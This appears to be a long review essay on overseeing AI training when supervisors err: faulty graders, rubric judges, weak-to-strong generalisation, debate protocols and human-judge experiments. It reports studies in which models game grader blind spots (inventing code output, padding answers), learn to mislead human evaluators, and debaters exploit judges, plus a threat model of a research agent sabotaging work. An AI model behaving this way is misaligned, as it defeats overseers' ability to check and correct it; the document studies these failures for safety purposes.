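Their method uses this early progress by replacing a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and its share has been growing. With half the labels wrong, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive labels and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. More than 90% of the answers it selected were right. Zhu and Kang tried five changes to the training algorithm, also with half the labels wrong, and none improved accuracy by more than two points on every test. Correcting the labels may work better than adjusting the algorithm, though the two groups used different models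 and data.

However, the theory assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong label. This is reasonable for school mathematics, but it fails if the model has learned the same misconception as the people who wrote the answer key. The method could then replace a correct label with a common mistake. An overseer would be safer using the method to choose which labels an expert should recheck.

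### How optimisation finds a judge's blind spots

Unlike a wrong entry in an answer key, which affects one question, a judge's blind spot can affect every question. If a model finds a way of writing that the judge wrongly accepts, it will write that way more often as training continues. The judge's error rate can therefore be far higher at the end of training than in any test run beforehand.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding faults to a perfect grader of arithmetic problems. One faulty grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code and invent its output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect grader. Another grader accepted any answer that contained "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word but still did most of the arithmetic properly, and its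 accuracy levelled off at about 64%. The outcome depended on how common the behaviour the faulty grader rewarded was at the start of training, and on whether it usually occurred alongside correct answers.

Wrongly rejecting answers did less damage. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and went on improving.

A grader that makes fewer errors could train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues first had a grader accept answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the model ended up less accurate because every error pushed the model in the same direction. An answer key based on published effect sizes could cause a similar problem, since those sizes tend to be too large.

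Selecting answers by a judge's score also selects for the judge's bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Suppose that quality and bias vary equally and independently among 100 answers, and that there is no noise. On average, half of the top answer's lead over the mean score will come from quality and half from bias, so the answer will still tend to be better than average. But quality can fall if the features the judge overrates make answers worse, for instance if the judge gives long answers higher scores and the model pads them with doubtful claims.

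Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had seen such a fall in 2023 with reward models, which predict people's preferences. They trained models against one reward model and measured the results with a second, which stood in for the truth. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the second score began to fall once training passed a certain point. People also miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback made people more likely to approve of a model's answers but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

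The most informative recent experiment relied on the kind of rubric now used to train models on medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

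Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited during training, 39% were wrongly credited early on and 65% by the end. In science, this share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Larger models trained with the weak judge on medical questions showed the same pattern as the small one. The panel can be wrong too, but Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

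The judges sometimes accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a criterion required an answer to mention drug interactions and name an example, a judge might accept an answer that did only one of these. Splitting each compound criterion into separate ones should remove some of these errors. Judges also gave credit for points that an answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but the proportions of each kind were similar.

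A better judge solved only part of the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge, but judges who saw only the answers preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same in medical consultations. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons and another in nearly all. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so a model could raise its score by adding material, some of it wrong. Even if everything in a physician-written rubric is correct, it may leave out the most important errors.

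Such failures also limit what J can predict. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If errors were random, a judge with 81% accuracy would have a J of about 0.62, easily enough for learning. An overseer should therefore measure a judge's accuracy on the model's current answers throughout training and check which wrong answers the judge accepts.

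### Can a student outgrow its teacher?

If a model always copied its supervisor's mistakes, people could never train one to be more reliable than themselves. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023, using a weak model in place of the human. They trained the weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels alone. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between itself and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. If the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model could reach 90% with correct labels, a score of 75% would recover half the gap. Weak-to-strong generalisation is when a stronger model becomes more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it.

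Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 cases as suitable or unsuitable for drug X and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, no simple rule fits them, so the simple rule that best fits the labels is the correct one. A student that learns this rule will be right on nearly every new case. But if all 200 errors concern patients over seventy, a student can fit every label by learning the correct rule plus a mistaken exception for older patients. That student will be right 80% of the time, no more often than the supervisor.

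According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. An expert who is right 85% of the time but always misjudges older patients could produce a worse student than one who is right 80% of the time and errs at random.

The improvement can be large in theory. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed simplified neural networks and found conditions under which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Making the teacher's error ten times smaller would then make the student's a hundred times smaller. They also found conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

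Other explanations concern the student itself and how it is trained. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats weak labels as a way to draw out knowledge the strong model already has. On this view, the labels mainly indicate which task to do, so they can still be useful when many of them are wrong. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists conditions that earlier theories relied on, including a student with greater capacity than its teacher and training that stops before the student fully learns the teacher's errors. A developer who trains for too long on weak labels could therefore lose some of the benefit.

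*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that closely imitating a weaker model pulls a stronger student down towards that model's level and damages abilities the student already had. It proposes training the student on the difference between two teachers, one stronger than the other. *Trust Functions* (2026) filters out doubtful labels instead. It trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is right, and gives the student only the most trustworthy ones. A developer with human teachers can't read their internal activity in this way, and would have to use something like their stated confidence.

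The main uncertainty is whether a human supervisor's errors resemble a weak model's. Weak models make many mistakes because they lack ability, and a strong model may find no pattern in those mistakes. People's mistakes often come from shared beliefs, and language models are trained on millions of documents that express them. A strong student could easily learn to predict what a doctor would say, errors included, rather than what is true. Zhu and Kang's experiment is a warning because the wrong labels were answers the model itself had given. The model earned rewards far more easily on these than on correct labels, and it ended up less accurate than it would have been if trained on correct labels.

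### Training on consistency without human labels

Another response to unreliable supervisors is to leave them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. The second term counts logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this term, the algorithm could do well by labelling everything "true". The algorithm starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the total.

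Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones on tests of common misconceptions and mathematical solutions. They did better than models trained on ordinary human labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, while the unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in this way. On average, it matched a version trained on the company's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

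The method can only find concepts that the model already has and treats as relevant. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and it did no better than chance.

Unsupervised elicitation could also find a concept other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods on data where something else stood out. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Most methods were also about as confident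 about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so their results don't directly refute those of Wen and colleagues. But they identify a serious problem with using consistency as a guide to truth. A false theory can be highly consistent, as the acid theory of ulcers was. For a model trained on the medical literature of 1970, labels based on that theory might well have been easier to predict from one another than the correct labels.

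A cruder form of self-training takes the model's most common answer to each question as the label. This can work well at first, even when most of the labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe one case in which only 37% of the labels were right but 92% of the marks were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong label and so correctly received zero. The marks can become less reliable later, as the model's answers become more alike. In a longer experiment, the share of correct marks fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the model's average reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

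A modest amount of outside checking can prevent this. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

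## Can debate and task decomposition work when the human judge errs?

Somebody has to supply correct labels to keep self-training accurate, but some questions are too large for any one person to judge. Decomposition splits such a question into smaller ones, as in the earlier example of drug X and patients over seventy, and keeps splitting them until a person can judge each piece. People or AI systems then combine the answers.

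Judging every piece soon takes too much work. If each question splits into ten, three rounds of splitting produce 1,000 pieces. In debate, one AI system, usually called Alice, gives an answer and the sub-claims that support it. A second system, Bob, picks a sub-claim to dispute, Alice breaks it into smaller ones, and Bob picks again. The debaters follow a single branch, and the person judges only the last piece (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). If a claim is false, at least one of the sub-claims offered for it must be false too, so a capable Bob can trace the mistake to something the person can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the amount a judge has to inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, so going from a thousand inputs to a million would roughly double the judge's work.

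### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 judgements, all of which must be right, and a person gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy, the figure is 82%.

Debate can avoid this problem because the person judges only one of the 20 sub-claims, but whether it does depends on how Bob chooses which one to dispute. Suppose Alice is honest and all 20 of her sub-claims are true. If Bob disputes one at random, the judge wrongly sides with him 5% of the time. If he can predict which sub-claims the judge will get wrong, he wins whenever there is at least one, which is 64% of the time. A dishonest Alice can likewise place her false step where the judge will accept it. Debaters who are rewarded for winning have a reason to learn to predict the judge's mistakes, just as models learn to exploit a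 grader's blind spots.

Asking several people about each piece and taking the majority answer helps a lot if their errors are independent. The table shows the chance that all 20 answers are right when each person is 95% accurate. In the last column, everyone makes the same mistake on 2% of questions and errs independently on the rest.

| People per question | Errors independent | Shared mistake on 2% of questions |
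|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 98% | 66% |
| Upper limit | 100% | 67% |

Even a small correlation between people's errors sharply limits what a panel can achieve, so a hundred experts may be only as reliable as a few independent ones.

### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving of AISI, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a way to allow for the human judge's systematic errors without knowing where they are. He models the judge as an oracle, which answers any question but does not reveal how. An oversight procedure can deal with random errors by asking the same question enough times, but to get round a systematic error it has to reach the conclusion through different questions. Irving considers that a lot to ask of any procedure, so he assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which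 ones.

The protocol gives Bob, the critic, an extra power:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction ε of them.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

If the person is wrong on no more than ε of questions, Bob can mark and correct exactly those, so the person's mistakes cannot make a false statement win. But Bob can also change answers dishonestly, so Alice needs an argument that holds whichever answers he changes. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins at equilibrium (where neither can gain by changing strategy) if and only if such an argument exists.

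The drawback of this protection is that true statements with fragile support lose. Suppose a debate can draw on 20 equally likely questions and ε is 5%, so that Bob can change one answer. He can then defeat any argument that needs all 20 answers, but not one that needs 11 supporting answers and has 15.

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Irving expects that they could handle only errors with a fairly short description. Errors on "questions about patients over seventy" might qualify, but thousands of unrelated errors would not. Bob also could not write out his verdict on every possible question in advance, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, asking it each question as it comes up, and resetting it each time. Testing the copy on sample questions would show whether it rejects too many. However, the copy needs to have worked out a great deal before the debate begins.

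### Which questions does ε cover?

The fraction of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions are asked. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking. The two sets could be very different. A physician might be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions about medicines, with nearly all the errors involving rare interactions. If debaters learn to steer every dispute towards rare interactions, the physician could be wrong in most debates.

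If ε refers to ordinary questions, Bob can mark every question about rare interactions. This corrects the physician's errors but also lets him block any honest argument on the subject. If ε refers to the questions that debates reach, Bob's power is better proportioned, and developers can see those questions by running the debaters. But the physician's error rate on them may be far above 1%, and it can change whenever further training changes what the debaters ask.

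Another objection in the discussion of Irving's proposal illustrates the first of these problems. Suppose an infallible oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and a debate concerns one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob may be able to overwrite the answers to all of them, in which case Alice loses even when she is right.

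The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a more basic objection, that nobody can verify ε by experiment if the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with the person's. Irving replied that a team with more time and expertise can sometimes produce more accurate answers, and the differences between its answers and the person's give some idea of ε, provided the distribution of questions is known. Alternatively, he suggested, a developer could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for real work, then lower it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

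The first reply works for errors due to haste or ignorance. A team trained in the same way as the person will share some of the person's mistakes, so the comparison is likely to underestimate ε. Even with perfect reference answers, the person would have to answer about 300 questions without a mistake to show, at 95% confidence, that ε is at most 1%. The second reply establishes how much error the protocol can tolerate, which may be less than the person actually makes. Dai's objection therefore still holds for errors that nobody has noticed, which are the ones that most worry an overseer.

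### What a safety case needs from the judge

Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, use debate as the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. In one version, the agent works in an isolated data centre for 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and then sends back something like a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims:

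- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps that share below a set limit.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

These claims concern the AI system's error rate, whereas Irving's ε is the person's error rate. The two are connected because the second claim assumes "good human input", meaning that people's answers reward the truth reliably enough on the questions they judge. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. Even on such questions, AI safety researchers comparing pairs of research proposals initially agreed only about half the time. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this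 kind, and they present their sketch as a guide to what is missing.

Ordinary debate also assumes that a debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Even with a perfect judge, it fails against obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. For example, a dishonest Alice might offer a thousand plausible steps, one of them wrong, and Bob may know that the conclusion is false but not which step to dispute. Buhl and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem with a protocol in which Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim, but it works only if small changes in those probabilities do not change the conclusion.

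### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) make that condition a rule of the debate. Alice loses at once if Bob can show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few sub-claims.

One example is a statistical assumption that people would accept if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support it. If most of the papers actually don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. The rule forbids her from relying on a claim that only 50 of the 99 support it, because a single false claim could then be enough to mislead everyone, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

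The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob can choose sub-claims in such a way that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4. For an argument that needs every sub-claim to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims. If the debate goes down d levels, the chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least

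(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 runs would catch one 95% of the time. Each run ends with one human judgement, so this would take about 190 judgements, while checking everything would take 99³, or nearly a million.

In Li and colleagues' improved version of the earlier protocol, Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which one is false, so Alice can no longer protect herself by hiding a flaw well. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it uses the person only as an oracle.

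In this mathematics, however, the person's answers to the smallest questions are correct by definition. The protocol finds the conclusion that those answers imply, so a few wrong answers can change it unless the structure of the argument prevents that. If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, the majority survives 16 mistakes in one direction. A person who errs independently on 5% of papers would make about five mistakes, so the conclusion would be safe, whereas an argument that needs 20 right answers would have only a 36% chance of getting them all. But someone who reads a paper often can't tell whether it would replicate, and journals' preference for positive results can mislead readers of the whole literature in the same direction, so the majority could still be wrong.

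*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without the second debater, and so does not need to assume that one of two AI systems is truthful. It shows how to check a single AI system's work if the result would stay the same after a small fraction of the human answers changed. Without some such condition, a checker might have to verify every answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi think the condition is natural, because a result that depends on a few error-prone human answers does not mean much. Developers could make more tasks meet it by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though neither removes a misconception that everyone holds.

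The underlying idea is to spot-check the claimed human answers. If a false result requires more than 5% of them to be wrong, checking 59 at random will expose at least one wrong answer with 95% probability. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the procedure more efficient by saving the AI system's state and returning to it before each question, so that earlier questions cannot influence its answers. In their test, the checker consulted the oracle a median of about 76 times. Repeating the whole computation would have taken up to 67 million consultations. The oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits, so the test measured efficiency but not how well the method works when humans err. The method fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the checker does not reset.

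*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals more directly with human error by allowing for a person who performs a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in performing it. Users of the protocol must supply both rates, which again raises Dai's question of how to measure them.

A debater can manipulate the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways and can choose among them for other reasons. An AI system arguing truthfully that drug X works could select true evidence that also makes the judge distrust a rival drug. In their model, a debater biases each estimate slightly, by too little to lose the debate, and the information this conveys about an unrelated matter can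 grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist in one direction, which reduces the scope for manipulation but does not eliminate it.

### What happens when people judge debates?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or took part in another procedure, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general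 belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 right answers) to 57.6% (53), a statistically significant increase. In the comparison group, a single AI consultant argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and answered questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

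This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it produces reliable judges. With 92 people, the 57.6% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may be no better than chance. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

Combining judges' answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers after the debate and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Having the judges discuss their answers after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The most confident 28% of judgements were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements, so an overseer could use those and send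 the rest to someone with more expertise.

The study's title could give the wrong impression about AI judges. Most of the leading models, when not instructed to hold a false belief, started at about 85% accuracy or higher, far above where people finished. The models probably had many of the facts already, so they had less to gain. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

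When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from false beliefs, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Panels of copies of that model also tended to conform. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief switched to the correct answer only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect if their errors were strongly correlated.

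Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists verified them, so their answer key could contain errors. The experiment did not test decomposition, because the judges read whole debates on fairly simple factual questions. The debaters also did not search for claims on which a particular judge would err. Carro and colleagues call that danger "judge hacking", a term from theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, who show that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

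### Judges who know what the model thinks

In a debate, the judge ideally doesn't know which side the overseen model favours. In practice, people often see the model's answer first and assume that it is probably right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied 192 people in this position. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, questioned a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They knew that the chatbot was usually right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

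People's accuracy rose from 55% on their own to 71% with the chatbot's help, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its first answer.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how well people could tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Each person saw one question on which the chatbot was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. They therefore accepted about 82% of the chatbot's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. The difference between these rates, known as Youden's index, is about 0.2, which means such a judge provides a useful but weak training signal.

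Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73% compared with 69%), but those participants did better when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Good questioning also seemed to help. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people reached the right answer despite the chatbot's error, they had exposed contradictions in its replies, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had simply switched to supporting the right answer.

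In a second study, people used the internet to check long answers from GPT-4, another OpenAI model, and some also had GPT-4 guide their research. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer should therefore not treat a reviewer's growing confidence as proof that checking has worked. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has heard both sides would be a simple precaution.

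### Does debate help to train models?

Oversight has to produce training rewards as well as verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker AI judge gives a stronger model better rewards after hearing a critic. In Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper finds that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

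In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. A model trained alone learned to raise its score without solving the problems properly, and training through debate reduced this behaviour. The known answers made the result easy to verify, but they also mean the tasks were crisp. In a separate experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debate training improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

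### Putting the pieces back together

Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts of a problem stay fuzzy however finely people divide it. They apply this objection to a plan in which AI agents do more and more alignment research, and people use the results to estimate the probability that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. That estimate might depend partly on how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one. This question is already narrow, but experts can still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

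Even if people judge every piece correctly, they still have to combine the pieces, which Bowkis and colleagues argue is itself a fuzzy task. Debate usually treats an argument as a chain of logic, in which true sub-claims imply a true conclusion. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how correlated their errors could be.

A calculation based on their example of ten papers shows how much this matters. Suppose the new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone sees the evidence. Each paper reports a test that a safe system always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time, and the system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and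 if it is wrong, even a dangerous system passes every test. The probability of danger is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

If the chance that the theory is wrong were 1%, the probability of danger would be about 1%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on one judgement about the theory, and experts disagree on questions of this sort. Bob could raise the question in a debate, but the judge would still have to estimate the probability that the theory is wrong. Li and colleagues' sensitivity rule might not catch the problem. If Alice presents the ten papers as ten separate sub-claims, a conclusion based on a majority of them looks robust. The rule examines how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and a judge who believes the shared theory will approve all ten.

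Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, for example when two papers use the same technique. Bowkis and colleagues warn that others are hidden, and that groups of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly if a new system gains an ability that many earlier papers assumed it would lack. Choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an AI agent chooses them, people have to trust its view of which papers matter.

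They expect these problems to be worse when AI agents do the research. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they share their training. Some of these mistakes may be unlike human ones and hard for reviewers to recognise. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can review carefully.

### The case for automating the research anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith probably gives the best reply, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Much alignment research is experimental and looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He accepts that conceptual work is harder to check, because there is often no better test than having people think about it. But he expects automated experimental research to help with that too, since agents could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods for overseeing conceptual work.

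Other optimists add that people will go on reviewing the important results for some time after agents take over the routine work. If the agents keep making the same mistake, reviewers can notice it and change the agents' instructions. Research also involves many fuzzy judgements, but most of them may not matter much to the outcome. One reader of Bowkis and colleagues suggests that decision-makers who know the evidence is poor may rightly give it little weight, so a misleading body of research need not make them overconfident.

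These replies are strongest where an experiment can expose a mistake with little effort or risk. For example, anyone can test a new deception-detection method on today's models and drop it if it fails. But normal science can be slow to correct its mistakes. Single findings often fail to replicate, and the acid theory of ulcers lasted for decades. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has corrected many such errors through repeated attempts, but point out that alignment may not allow repeated attempts. If a dangerous system is wrongly judged safe, its developer may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

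They suggest experiments that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could take alignment projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, so that people know the results but the model does not, and measure how well teams of non-experts and AI agents reach the same conclusions. They could also have one group hide errors in a collection of papers and see which review methods help another group find them. The researchers would know where these errors are, although planted errors may be easier to recognise than those that a whole field shares.

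## How can an overseer tell who is right when a model contradicts the experts?

AI agents that do research will sometimes reach conclusions that specialists reject, and an overseer then has to choose between them without an answer key. A short calculation gives a starting point. If a model and the experts disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one side is right. If the model is right with probability m, the experts are right with probability e, and their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right in a disagreement is

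m(1 − e) / (m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e)

When a model and the experts disagree, the side that is right more often overall is always more likely to be right. If the experts are right 87% of the time, as a 77% agreement rate would imply, a model that is right 95% of the time is right in about 74% of its disagreements with them. A model that is right 80% of the time is right in only about 37% of them.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 99% of the time |
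|---|---|---|---|
| Experts right 62% of the time | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| Experts right 87% of the time | 37% | 74% | 94% |
| Experts right 98% of the time | 8% | 28% | 67% |

An overseer can therefore be right to believe a model over one hurried reviewer but wrong to believe the same model over a settled consensus. When a question has many possible answers, both sides can also be wrong. If the model is 95% accurate, the expert is 87% accurate, and their wrong answers never coincide, the model is right in 71% of disagreements, compared with 74% when there are only two possible answers.

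Even a 74% chance that the model is right may not justify acting on its answer. For example, a model might rate drug X as safe for patients over seventy when their doctors do not. If wrongly giving the drug would do five times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, the overseer should side with the model only if its chance of being right is above five in six, or 83%.

### Where the calculation fails

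The formula uses average accuracy, but an overseer usually hears the model's argument before deciding. A convincing argument is evidence that the model is right only if right answers convince people more often than wrong ones. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people accepted about 82% of a chatbot's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. At those rates, finding the model convincing would raise the probability that it is right only from 74% to 79%.

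If developers have trained the model to win approval, that small gain can disappear, because the errors that remain after training will tend to be convincing. The model can also become less accurate on the questions reviewers cannot check while its average accuracy still looks good. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that assistants trained on people's preferences can favour a user's beliefs over the truth. A model that contradicts the experts may therefore only be agreeing with the user.

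The model and the experts can also learn the same mistake from a faulty literature. They then agree on the wrong answer, so an overseer who investigates only disputes will miss it. Suppose they share a mistake on 4% of questions and err independently on the rest, with the same overall accuracies of 95% for the model and 87% for the experts. The model is then right in 91% of disagreements. But when the two sides agree, they are wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% if all their errors were independent.

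The literature can also distort the accuracy figures that go into the formula. If an answer key repeats those shared mistakes, a model that scores 95% on it is right only 91% of the time. Some specialists may also know from unpublished work that a result is wrong while a model still repeats it from the journals, in which case the disagreement is a sign that the model is out of date.

### When physicists and models disagreed

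Physics has some well-documented disputes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their answers from specialists. A typical problem requires applying known techniques to a new case and would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and programming tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each.

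The model's score looked lower at first because its answers to several other problems differed from the experts'. When the experts re-examined these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model was right every time. This is strong evidence for the model's answers, because a physicist can check them by redoing the calculations, regardless of how persuasive the model is. The answers were also hard-to-guess numbers, so the model is unlikely to have matched the corrected ones by luck. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so their answers were not fully independent of AI.

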